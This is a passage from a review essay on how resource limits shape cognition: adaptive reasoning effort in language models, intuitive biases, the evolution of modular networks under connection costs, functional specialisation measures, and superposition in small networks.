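Models trained without a penalty for using tokens often have the opposite problem, overthinking, which Zhu and Li (2025) describe in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* as long, redundant reasoning even on trivial questions. The first solution a model reaches is usually right, and the later ones add little. Xiang and colleagues report an extreme case in which DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, each wrote more than 10,000 tokens in response to "What is 2 + 3?"

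The argument from limited resources predicts this waste, because nothing in such training selects against useless tokens. A model can still match effort to difficulty to some extent without a penalty on tokens. DeepScaleR used 2.41 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones before Xiang and colleagues added their penalty, perhaps simply because hard problems take more steps to solve. To show that a penalty matters, researchers therefore need to compare models trained with and without one, since a model may use more tokens on harder questions either way.

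### How deployed models set effort

In the leading commercial models, the user and the model both control effort. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than at higher levels. The model decides when and how much to think, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. For somewhat older Claude models, Anthropic says that a simple factual question may get no thinking, but that at max effort the model always thinks.

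Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting affects the model's reasoning as well as how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking with the user.

OpenAI's users also choose a reasoning level. *Using GPT-6* lists settings from low to max for GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither Sol nor the more capable GPT-6 Astra can be set to use no reasoning, but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can. Anthropic's range is similar. Users cannot turn thinking off in Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, but they can in Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume tasks, when effort is set to high or below. Both companies offer the option to turn reasoning off in models meant for tasks where speed and cost matter most.

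A lower effort level acts roughly like a larger penalty per token, except that the user sets it after training. These guides are instructions for customers, so they are poor evidence of how training produced the behaviour or whether it involved such a penalty.

Another approach uses a router, a separate program that sends each question either to a reasoning model or to one that answers directly. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's work from 2025 as an example. In their tests on MATH-500, the router RouteLLM used slightly fewer tokens than their adaptive 1.5-billion-parameter model but was less accurate (76.7% compared with 84.6%). RouteLLM also sent 31% of the 2024 AIME problems to the model that answers directly. A router produces two separate systems only because engineers built and connected them.

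### Intuitive errors in earlier and later models

Psychologists often study fast thinking through its mistakes. The Cognitive Reflection Test, for example, uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a similar problem, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and people have to say when the cave was half full. Many answer 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 new problems of this kind to people and to OpenAI models. The earliest and smallest models mostly gave irrelevant or odd answers. Larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often, and one of the largest GPT-3 models did so 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. ChatGPT-4 never gave the tempting wrong answer and got 96% of the problems right.

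ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but this explains only a small part of its improvement over earlier models. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer, it wrote no reasoning, and these quick answers were still right 88% of the time. Solved examples also improved GPT-3's quick answers. On problems about doubling, seven examples raised its accuracy from 12% to 92%.

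GPT-3's mistakes are weak evidence that resource constraints produce human-like intuition. The model learned from text written by people, and the test problems, though new, closely resembled well-known ones, so it may have copied the tempting wrong answers from that text. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest a different but compatible explanation, which is that these models were prone to such answers because they could not deliberate without writing out their reasoning.

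Later models still show traces of this pattern. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested the open OLMo3 models during pre-training, using 200 variants of each problem. After enough training, the 32-billion-parameter model began to switch between the intuitive answer and the correct one. The 7-billion-parameter model gave mostly intuitive answers on two of the problems. The paper interprets correct answers as slow, System 2 thinking, but ChatGPT-4's results without written reasoning show that correct answers can also be quick.

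Finished models still show some such biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. When judging how common certain words were, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of treating things that come easily to mind as more frequent. On a test of confirmation bias, they did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, to invent new reflection problems instead of solving existing ones, and then to correct their own failures. It reports systematic failures of reflection, though all eight models are now well behind the best.

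### Two modes in one set of weights

In people, fast and slow control depend on partly different brain circuits. In most of these language models, the same weights produce both, and in Xu and colleagues' model they also determine which mode it uses. Slow reasoning is a long series of the same quick steps, each producing one token, which Hagendorff and colleagues compare to a person working through a problem in a notebook. A researcher therefore can't remove the slow mode and leave the fast one intact. Moskovitz and colleagues could do this because their model had two networks. Training a language model in one mode can also change how it behaves in the other.

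Many language models spend little effort on easy questions and much more on hard ones, which fits a loose description of dual processes well. They fit the stricter definition of dual-process control less well, because distinct quick and slow modes appear mainly where designers supplied them. This is unsurprising, since a language model can always write one more token and so does not need the start-up effort that might favour separate modes in an animal.

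Language models also differ from people in which mode acts like a habit. In the Stroop task, people's quick response interferes with the deliberate one, whereas in language models trained by reward, the slow response is often the harder one to suppress. Zhu and Li cite studies in which such models often reasoned even when told to go straight to the answer, while models trained on worked examples followed the instruction. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

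## Why networks evolve separate parts

A language model can use the same weights to answer quickly or slowly, but brains and many other biological networks are more divided. Their genes, proteins or nerve cells tend to form groups whose members interact mainly with one another, a pattern called structural modularity. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, point out that simulated evolution nearly always ends with non-modular networks, even when it starts with modular ones. Non-modular solutions are more numerous and usually work slightly better, and adding some link between modules almost always raises fitness. An explanation of biological modularity therefore has to identify something that these simulations leave out.

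### Measuring modularity

The usual score, Q, compares the share of a network's links that fall inside its modules with the share expected by chance. For a network with m links,

Q = the sum, over all modules, of [k/m − (d/2m)²],

where k is the number of links inside a module and d is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the module if the link ends were paired at random. Researchers look for the division into modules that gives the highest Q.

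Suppose A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single link joins C to D. The network has seven links and fourteen link ends, seven in each triangle. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, so Q is 0.357. Putting A, B and D in one group and C, E and F in the other gives a Q of −0.214. Adding links from A to E and from B to F would lower the best possible Q to 0.167. With no links between the triangles, Q would be 0.5.

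### Modules of the mind

Psychologists and philosophers also use the word "module", usually for a part of the mind rather than a cluster of connections in a network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine typical features of such modules in 1983, including speed, automatic operation and dedicated brain circuits. The most important was informational encapsulation, which means that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but reasoning was not, because anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe.

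Many evolutionary psychologists go further and argue that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason and plan. They can argue this because they define a module less strictly. In *Modularity in cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban define modules by their functional specialisation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, the view's fullest defender, requires only that damage can impair one module without impairing the others, and that the rest of the mind has no access to a module's inner workings. A mind could meet these conditions even if its wiring had a Q of zero.

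Carruthers argues that the mind must consist of modules, partly because resources are limited. A mental process must finish with the time and energy available, so he infers that it can have access to only part of what the mind knows. Samuels replies that a process can have access to everything as long as it doesn't consult everything, just as a person with access to a whole library can look something up in one book.

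Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue instead that our ancestors faced many distinct problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that specialised systems would have solved these faster and more reliably. Samuels doubts this too, because a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. If so, the argument does not rule out an alternative that needs fewer resources.

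Scarcity might favour shared parts as well as specialised ones. In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) suggests that it is often easier for evolution to put an existing circuit to a new use than to build another. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Each experiment subtracted the activity in a control task, so common features such as looking at a screen don't alone explain the overlap. Anderson found the same pattern after dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions.

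Reuse also occurs in much simpler nervous systems. Anderson and Finlay (2014) report in *Allocating structure to function* that a single smell neuron in the worm *C. elegans* can make the animal approach an odour or avoid it, depending on which signalling chemicals are present.

In *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, Ritchie and Carruthers reply that Anderson's data support only forms of reuse that are compatible with Carruthers's theory. This seems right, because Carruthers doesn't require each module to have its own circuits, and Anderson himself allows that separate functions might share brain regions. But the reply shows that the theory puts few constraints on wiring, so we need a different kind of argument to explain why networks form clusters.

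### Modules that make later adaptation easier

Herbert Simon made the classic argument for separate parts in 1962, with a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts, and whenever one is interrupted, the unfinished assembly falls apart. One builds the whole watch in a single assembly. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each step, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, and the second needs about 1,200.

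The biological version of the argument is that a mutation in one module leaves the others working, so a modular species can adapt to new conditions faster. It assumes that conditions keep changing, that mutations do less damage in modular networks, and that selection can favour modularity because it speeds up adaptation. The last assumption is the weakest, because faster adaptation helps an organism's descendants but may not help the organism itself. Selection for faster adaptation also can't begin until a network is modular enough to adapt faster, so it doesn't explain how the first modules arose.

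Carruthers makes a similar argument about the mind, claiming that a complex system can evolve only if selection can modify each part separately. Critics answer that many traits can't change separately. An animal can't easily evolve a different number of lungs, for example, because the number depends on the same mechanisms that make its body symmetrical. Development also seems to limit how much one brain area can change in size without others changing.

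### Goals that change but share sub-problems

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed a more specific condition, that goals must keep changing but successive goals must share sub-problems. They evolved logic circuits that had to work out whether exactly one of x and y was true and whether exactly one of w and z was true. One goal was to report whether both answers were yes, and the other was to report whether at least one was. When the goal stayed the same, evolution typically produced compact circuits without distinct modules. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits typically had one module for each sub-problem and a third that combined the results. Only a few connections had to change after each switch.

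Kashtan and colleagues later showed why this works in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two inputs and two outputs, and a and b are the strengths of the connections from the inputs to the first output. Fitness falls with the network's error and with the sum of its squared connection strengths multiplied by a small number ε.

The first goal requires inputs of 1 and 1 to produce outputs of 1 and 1, so a + b must equal 1. The fittest solution sets a and b both to one-half, because their squares then add up to one-half, compared with 1 for the modular solution, where a is 1 and b is 0. The second goal requires inputs of 1 and −1 to produce outputs of 1 and −1, so a − b must equal 1. Only the modular solution meets both conditions. The same reasoning applies to the second output, so each output comes to depend on a single input when the goals alternate quickly enough.

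Alternating goals also speed up evolution. With a constant goal, the time needed to reach the best solution is proportional to 1/ε, because nearly all the remaining improvement comes from small reductions in connection strength. With alternating goals, the error pushes the network towards the modular solution, and the time needed hardly depends on ε. If the goals stop alternating, the modules gradually disappear. If the goals have no good solution in common, the network keeps moving between them and does badly at both.

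The explanation therefore depends on a particular kind of change at a suitable speed. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. It also isn't clear how many natural environments change in this way. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) found that bacteria from more changeable environments tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the problems posed by those environments had sub-problems in common.

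Other pressures could also produce separate parts. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), one set of genes must produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, as genes do in different parts of a body. Modules let the genes produce a new pattern without disrupting the old ones. This explanation doesn't require goals to change repeatedly, so it may suit the organs of plants and animals better.

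### A charge on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a simpler explanation, which the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had suggested in 1899. Connections use material and energy, and long ones delay signals. If the networks that do a job with the least wiring tend to be modular, selection against unnecessary wiring will produce modules even when the environment never changes.

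The main task used an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to determine whether both sides contained an object. The network had eight inputs, one output and up to fourteen nodes in three layers between them. Its fitness depended on how many of the 256 possible retina patterns it classified correctly.

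Each trial began with 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Mutations could add or remove connections, change their strength, or change how easily a node became active. In 50 trials, selection favoured accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, with each inner node placed to minimise this sum. Accuracy always counted, but wiring affected selection only 25% of the time. The results were much the same when wiring always counted.

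| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and a charge on wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one node solving the left half and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

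By the grading used earlier, these modules count as having emerged without special provision. However, in 44% of the trials with the connection penalty, the best division of the network into modules did not separate the left inputs from the right.

The inputs for the two halves sat on opposite sides of the network, and this layout alone might have made a penalty on connection length favour left and right modules. Clune and colleagues shuffled the inputs' positions, and the median modularity score (Q) was still 0.35. Penalising the number of connections, regardless of length, also raised both modularity and accuracy. Replacing the wiring score with a random number did not, so the effect wasn't due just to having a second objective. Modules also failed to appear when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, because selection for accuracy kept the number of connections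 up.

For the adaptation tests, Clune and colleagues first collected 50 networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections and 50 that had evolved without it, all of which performed the original task perfectly. This took 110 trials with the penalty and 320 without it. They then switched the task to detecting an object on either side and ran each network 50 times. They also repeated the experiment in the opposite direction. Networks that had evolved with the penalty kept it after the switch, so they may have adapted faster because they were modular, because they had fewer connections to adjust, or because the penalty still applied.

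Networks evolved with a penalty on connections in an unchanging environment became about as modular as networks evolved with goals that changed at the most effective rate. Combining the penalty with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

### Why accuracy alone does not produce modules

There were about 10⁹⁰ possible networks, far too many to test them all, so Clune and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for accurate networks with every combination of wiring cost and modularity. It found perfect networks throughout this range, including many with a lot of wiring and little modularity. A network that already answers every question correctly gains no accuracy from becoming modular, so selection for accuracy does not favour changing its structure.

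Among the networks on the map that solved the task perfectly with little wiring, those with the least were the most modular. Penalising wiring therefore moved populations towards the modular part of the map. Without the penalty, many populations stayed in regions with more wiring and no perfect solutions, which helps explain their lower accuracy. Networks with fewer connections may also have been easier to evolve because there was less to adjust.

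Kashtan and colleagues' model also penalised connections, but it favoured tangled networks when the goal stayed constant. It penalised the square of each connection's strength rather than the number of connections. Replacing one connection of strength 1 with two of strength one-half halves that penalty but doubles the number of connections. A penalty on number would therefore favour the modular solution to their first goal over the tangled one, although it wouldn't distinguish the modular solution from a network in which both outputs copy the first input. Weight decay also penalises squared strength, so in this example it would favour the tangled solution. Knowing only that connections are penalised is therefore not enough to predict modules.

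### Hierarchy and modularity as by-products

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides explanations of modularity into two classes. In the first, modularity evolves because it is itself advantageous. In the second, it is a side effect of something else, such as mutations that duplicate genes. The connection-cost explanation belongs to the second class.

The best evidence that modularity can be a side effect of penalising wiring comes from a task that does not divide into separate parts. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. The penalty still raised modularity (Q), though Q stayed lower than on the task that divided into left and right.

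This happens partly because of how Q works. A chain of twelve nodes, each linked only to its neighbours, has no dense clusters, but cutting it into three equal stretches gives a Q of about 0.48. That is higher than the 0.357 for the two triangles, because only two of the chain's eleven links cross the cuts. A sparse network can score well on Q merely because it has few links, so a high score alone doesn't show that the parts do separate jobs.

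Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, confirmed that random networks with fewer connections tend to be more modular. For each possible number of connections, they generated 20,000 networks without selection, requiring only a path from every input to the output. The networks with fewer connections also tended to be more hierarchical, meaning that they had modules within modules.

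They also evolved networks to solve logic problems in which each answer depended on the answers to smaller problems. When selection penalised connections, the networks became more hierarchical, solved more of the smaller problems as intermediate steps, and adapted faster when the task changed. Without the penalty, they tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer.

To test whether the hierarchy was just a consequence of the modules, Mengistu and colleagues rewarded low Q as well as accuracy and low wiring cost. The resulting networks were no more modular than those selected for accuracy alone, but they were still more hierarchical. They also solved more of the smaller problems and adapted faster, though the researchers caution that sparse wiring may explain some or all of the faster adaptation. Penalising connections can therefore help a network divide a problem into steps even when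 selection works against modules.

Clune and colleagues suggest that a penalty on connections may create the first modules as a by-product, and that selection for the ability to adapt can then strengthen them. This would solve the main problem with Simon's argument, which is that selection can't favour modules for their benefits before any exist.

### Wiring in nervous systems

Nervous systems seem to economise on wiring. Anderson describes a study by Christopher Cherniak and colleagues, which found that the layout of 57 areas of the cat's cortex comes close to minimising the total length of the known connections between them. But Cherniak and colleagues took the connections as given and examined only where the areas were placed. Evolution can save wire by moving connected areas closer together without making the network any more modular. Pressure to save wire can explain modules only if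 it also affects which connections exist.

Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha (2010), in *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, measured modularity (Q) in the network that controls nearly all of the worm's behaviour. They included both chemical and electrical connections among its 279 connected neurons. The best division had six modules and a Q of 0.49. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, Q averaged only 0.26. The worm's network is therefore much more modular than expected by chance, though another method found only three modules and a lower Q.

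Pan and colleagues conclude that the need to save wire and the need for fast communication together can't fully explain the worm's modules, and suggest that the way the worm processes information also matters. If saving wire were the main reason for the modules, each should occupy its own part of the body. Neurons in the same module often did lie close together, but seven of the fifteen pairs of modules showed no clear separation along the worm. Treating the worm's ganglia, which are groups of neighbouring nerve cells, as the modules gave a Q of only 0.20.

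The human brain also seems to accept longer wiring in exchange for other benefits. Anderson found that language uses more widely scattered regions than vision or attention. If the brain only minimised wiring, the regions that support language should be close together. He suggests that language evolved partly by reusing circuits that already existed in different places, and that the benefit of reuse outweighed the extra wiring.

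### Networks in artificial space and evolved reservoirs

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues trained recurrent networks whose units had positions in three-dimensional space. They penalised strong connections between distant units, with a penalty that also depended on how easily signals could travel between those units through the rest of the network. These networks became more modular than ones trained with an ordinary penalty on connection strength, and units that carried similar information tended to lie near one another. Gradient descent can therefore produce modules too, but here the researchers had to add the penalty that favoured them.

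Lower connection cost doesn't always produce modules. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with random, fixed connections and a trained output layer. Dehghani selected them only for how accurately they predicted the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard mathematical model of chaos in space and time. Over the generations, average connection cost fell from about 68 to about 29, but average modularity (Q) stayed within 0.002 of zero.

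Dehghani nevertheless describes the reservoirs as having converged on an intermediate level of modularity, about 0.44. This figure comes from rescaling Q so that the lowest value in the population, −0.028, becomes 0 and the highest, 0.036, becomes 1. On this scale, 0.44 corresponds to a Q of about zero (0.028/0.064 ≈ 0.44), so the reservoirs had almost no modularity.

This result doesn't refute the connection-cost explanation, because connections carried no penalty and evolution had little chance to produce modules. It could change only five settings, including the reservoir's size and the number of connections per node, and couldn't control which nodes were connected. In Clune and colleagues' work, mutations could add or remove individual links.

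### Parts with goals of their own

In *Selection processes for subagents*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd asks when selection might produce subagents, which are modules with goals of their own. He offers five conjectures, all untested. One is that subagents might arise in the animal described earlier, which prepares to fight and to flee at the same time.

Two of these explanations build on changing goals. Training might find several small circuits, each pursuing one goal, more easily than a single large circuit that balances all the goals, because each small circuit needs fewer parameters. Alternatively, an animal that always needs food but only sometimes faces predators might evolve separate systems for feeding and avoiding predators, because a mutation that harmed one system would leave the other working.

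Another conjecture is that an animal that has to predict how others will behave might simulate them as agents and then use the simulations in its own decisions. The remaining suggestion is that a mind might work better if some of its parts challenge others. In many reinforcement learning systems, for example, one part chooses actions and another evaluates them, but designers normally supply both. Kidd asks whether such an arrangement could arise without a designer.

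Kidd proposes testing the fight-or-flee case with a network that must prepare its response before learning a crucial fact, which reaches only its last layer. Separate clusters, each preparing for one version of that fact, would support his conjecture. He also suggests testing whether deeper networks become more modular when a task divides easily.

A reader of the post proposed a suitable task, finding the median of two equal-sized sets of numbers. If every number in the first set is smaller than every number in the second, the median lies halfway between the largest of the first and the smallest of the second. The network can then process each set separately and combine the results at the end. The more the sets overlap, the more it has to compare numbers across them, so the experimenter can control how easily the task divides.

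To show that a network in these experiments contains subagents, an experimenter would have to find clusters and show that each one ranks possible outcomes and selects actions that lead to the ones it ranks highly. Finding clusters would not be enough, because modules can solve separate parts of a problem without having goals, as they did in Kashtan and Alon's circuits.

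## Why separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions

A cluster of connections shows which neurons communicate most, but not what those neurons do. Two clusters might do the same job, or each might do half of every job. Researchers therefore need to test separately for functional specialisation, in which different parts do different jobs.

Neuroscientists usually look for specialisation by recording activity or studying damage. Recordings show which parts of a brain are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) repeats Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's comparison with a speedometer, which shows how fast a car is going but not what makes it move. Damage gives better evidence, especially a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and leaves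 another intact, while damage to a second part does the reverse. But suitable injuries are rare in people, and conclusions drawn from damage to one place at a time can still be wrong.

An experimenter can record every neuron in an artificial network and switch off any of them, but testing one part in isolation is harder. The part has always received signals from the rest of the network, so it will probably fail without them. Retraining it to work alone may teach it something it did not do before.

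### A task that needs only one bit

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, designed a task that a network could solve with two almost independent parts. Their network had two halves, each with 100 fully interconnected neurons, and the researchers varied the number of connections between the halves. Each half received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one half's digit if the digits were both odd or both even, and the other half's digit otherwise. The answer came from whichever half produced the more confident output.

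Suppose the rule is to report the left digit when both digits are odd or both are even, and the right digit otherwise. If the left digit is 3 and the right digit is 8, the left half needs only a signal that the other digit is even to leave the answer to the right half. That signal carries one bit of information, whereas identifying one digit out of ten takes about 3.3 bits. Each half can therefore specialise in recognising its own digit and ignore everything about the other except whether it is odd or even.

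In one of their three tests of specialisation, Béna and Goodman used a bottleneck, a layer of only five neurons between each half of the network and its output. After the main training, they retrained only the connections from these five neurons to the output, so that it named one of the two digits. A specialised half should do well on its own digit and badly on the other. Without the bottleneck, the test could not reveal specialisation, because 100 neurons preserve so much of the original picture that a retrained output could name the digit even if the connections within the half were random.

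Weight masks show which connections a task relies on. Béna and Goodman kept the strength of every connection fixed and trained a mask to select the 5% of connections that best identified a given digit with the rest switched off. In a specialised network, the mask for the left digit should select connections in the left half. Masks can find useful sub-networks even in an untrained network, so they checked that their masks worked much better on trained networks.

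The third measure, correlation, needs no retraining. It compares one half's activity in pairs of trials that share one digit. If the left half responds only to the left digit, its activity should be similar whenever that digit is the same, whatever the right digit is.

Each measure gives a figure for a half's own digit and another for the other digit, which combine into the score

(own − other) / (own + other).

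A half that identifies its own digit correctly 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time scores 0.5. A score of zero could mean that it identifies both digits perfectly or both badly, so Béna and Goodman also checked the accuracy for each digit. The bottleneck score can't reach 1 in practice, because even a fully specialised half would get the other digit right 10% of the time by chance, which limits its score to about 0.82. The 2025 version of the work corrects for chance.

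### How separate the wiring had to be

The modularity score Q has a simple form for this network. Let N be the number of neurons in each half and p the share of possible connections between the halves that exist. There are 2N² connections within the halves and 2pN² between them, so the share within the halves is 1/(1 + p). Chance would put half of the connections there. Subtracting one-half gives

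Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p),

which approaches a maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the halves disappear.

| p | Connections in each direction | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.41 | Weight-mask score starting to rise substantially |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | Bottleneck and correlation scores starting to rise |

Two of the three measures therefore rose only when Q was above about 0.49. Even then, 100 connections in each direction can carry far more than one bit. Training rewarded correct answers and didn't penalise the use of existing connections, so it didn't favour keeping the halves' functions separate.

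These thresholds do not transfer directly to other networks. The nervous system of *C. elegans* also has a Q of about 0.49, but it has six modules, and the maximum for six equal modules is 0.83. Relative to that maximum, the worm's wiring is much less separate than the digit network's was when specialisation began. Béna and Goodman also point out that their task requires unusually little communication, which may be why specialisation appeared only when there were so few connections. A task that required more might have a different threshold.

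### What else specialisation needs

In the 2025 version, Béna and Goodman replaced weight masks with ablation. They trained a single output to classify both digits from the whole network's activity, then switched off one half to see which digit the output could no longer classify. With 25 neurons in each half, all three measures still showed only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4.

They also varied the environment. When the two digits were usually the same, the halves did not specialise, because knowing one digit nearly always revealed the other. Specialisation was stronger when each half saw letters from a different set, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other. The digits in the original task were an easy case, since real-world features often go together. For example, a picture of a horse is more likely to have a green background than a picture of a car is.

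Specialisation appeared mainly when resources were very tight, but which resource mattered depended on the design. The number of connections between the halves mattered most when each half saw only its own digit, and the number of neurons mattered most when both halves saw both digits. In the second design, the halves divided the work when each was too small to recognise both digits. The specialisation was therefore a division of labour between halves that the designers had supplied.

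The measures missed at least one kind of specialisation. When the halves competed to give the answer, one half often made all the decisions while the other gave it information. This is also a division of labour, but the deciding half needed information about both digits, so the measures scored it as unspecialised.

Specialisation also changed during a trial. With many connections between the halves, it fell as soon as they began to communicate. If the pictures were noisy, so that each moment brought new information, it kept falling. When one digit appeared before the other, both halves at first carried information about the first digit. Once the second appeared, each half specialised in its own digit for a while before the difference faded. A single measurement at the end of a trial could therefore misrepresent how the network divides its work.

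### Penalising shared information

Researchers can also try to separate functions directly, without restricting connections. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided a network's neurons into two equal groups and penalised the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. The network had to remember two independent on/off settings, which brief pulses could change, but the researchers did not specify which group should remember which setting. A second network estimated the mutual information, and the penalty was proportional to this estimate.

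The penalty did not significantly change performance. The average error was 0.146 with it and 0.166 without it (p = 0.14). But it increased average specialisation from 0.07 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how differently the two groups' activity correlated with the two outputs.

However, 10 of the 20 runs failed to develop clearly modular wiring. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues describe in detail, one group did both jobs and the other produced little but noise. A group that carries no information can't share any, so a network can also reduce the penalty by silencing half its neurons. Tomoda and colleagues count all the failed runs as functionally specialised, but that term hardly fits a network in which one group did both jobs.

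Functions can also separate when the wiring does not. Tomoda and colleagues trained another network to separate two chaotic signals that had been mixed. Q was about 0.38 when calculated from correlations between neurons' activity, so the groups behaved quite differently, but only 0.09 when calculated from their connections. Removing a penalty on squared connection strength lowered the wiring-based Q to 0.01 but hardly changed the activity-based Q. In the successful runs of the memory task, activity also separated earlier in training than the wiring did.

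The designers supplied the groups, so only the assignment of jobs to groups emerged. The designers also penalised overlap between groups, which comes close to rewarding specialisation directly.

### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 neurons into four groups that competed to process each image. For each image, they set all but the most active group to zero. One term in the training objective rewarded a clear winner for each image. Another rewarded using all the groups equally, since otherwise one group might win every time and leave the others untrained. Neither term used the images' labels.

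On images from 100 classes, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Which group won depended far more on the image's class than in the ordinary network. The mutual information between winning group and class was 0.65, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network and a maximum of 1.39 for four groups. Classes of the same broad type, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

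Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with a penalty that concentrated its connections within the groups. Its accuracy was 57.7%, but the mutual information was only 0.05, so by this measure separate wiring again produced almost no separation of function.

Ablation gave a less clear result. The researchers assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, then switched off each group in turn. With competition, accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points more on a group's own classes than on other classes. The gap was almost as large in the ordinary network, at 10.6 points, and larger in the network with clustered wiring, at 21.9 points, although its classes were unevenly divided between the groups. In the next layer, the network with competition had the largest gap, at 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. Competition clearly sends different classes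 to different groups, but there is good evidence only in the later layer that it makes the network depend on those groups more selectively.

The designers again supplied the groups. They also added a rule that only one group could be active at a time and a reward for dividing the images evenly. Training determined which images went to which group. As with the three modes that Kassenaar and colleagues gave a language model, the labour was divided between supplied parts, and the division depended on a reward for balance.

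### How a shortage of neurons can favour sharing

A network that is short of neurons may do better by using each one for several purposes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that had to represent more features than they had neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture or a reference to a particular person in a text. In superposition, a network represents the extra features by letting them overlap, so one neuron helps represent several unrelated features.

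Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with two neurons and three features: red, green and blue. Giving each neuron one colour would leave no room for the third. Instead, the activity of the two neurons can be treated as a point on a plane, with the colours represented by arrows 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−½, √3/2), blue = (−½, −√3/2).

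If several colours are present, their arrows add up. To recover each colour, the network measures how far the total points in that colour's direction, then replaces any negative number with zero, a step called a ReLU. The recovered list is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is the matrix whose columns are the three arrows, x is the list of colours present, and b is an adjustment, which is zero in this example.

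| Colours present | Red, green, blue before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single colour perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two colours are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel out, so the network gives the same output for white as for black.

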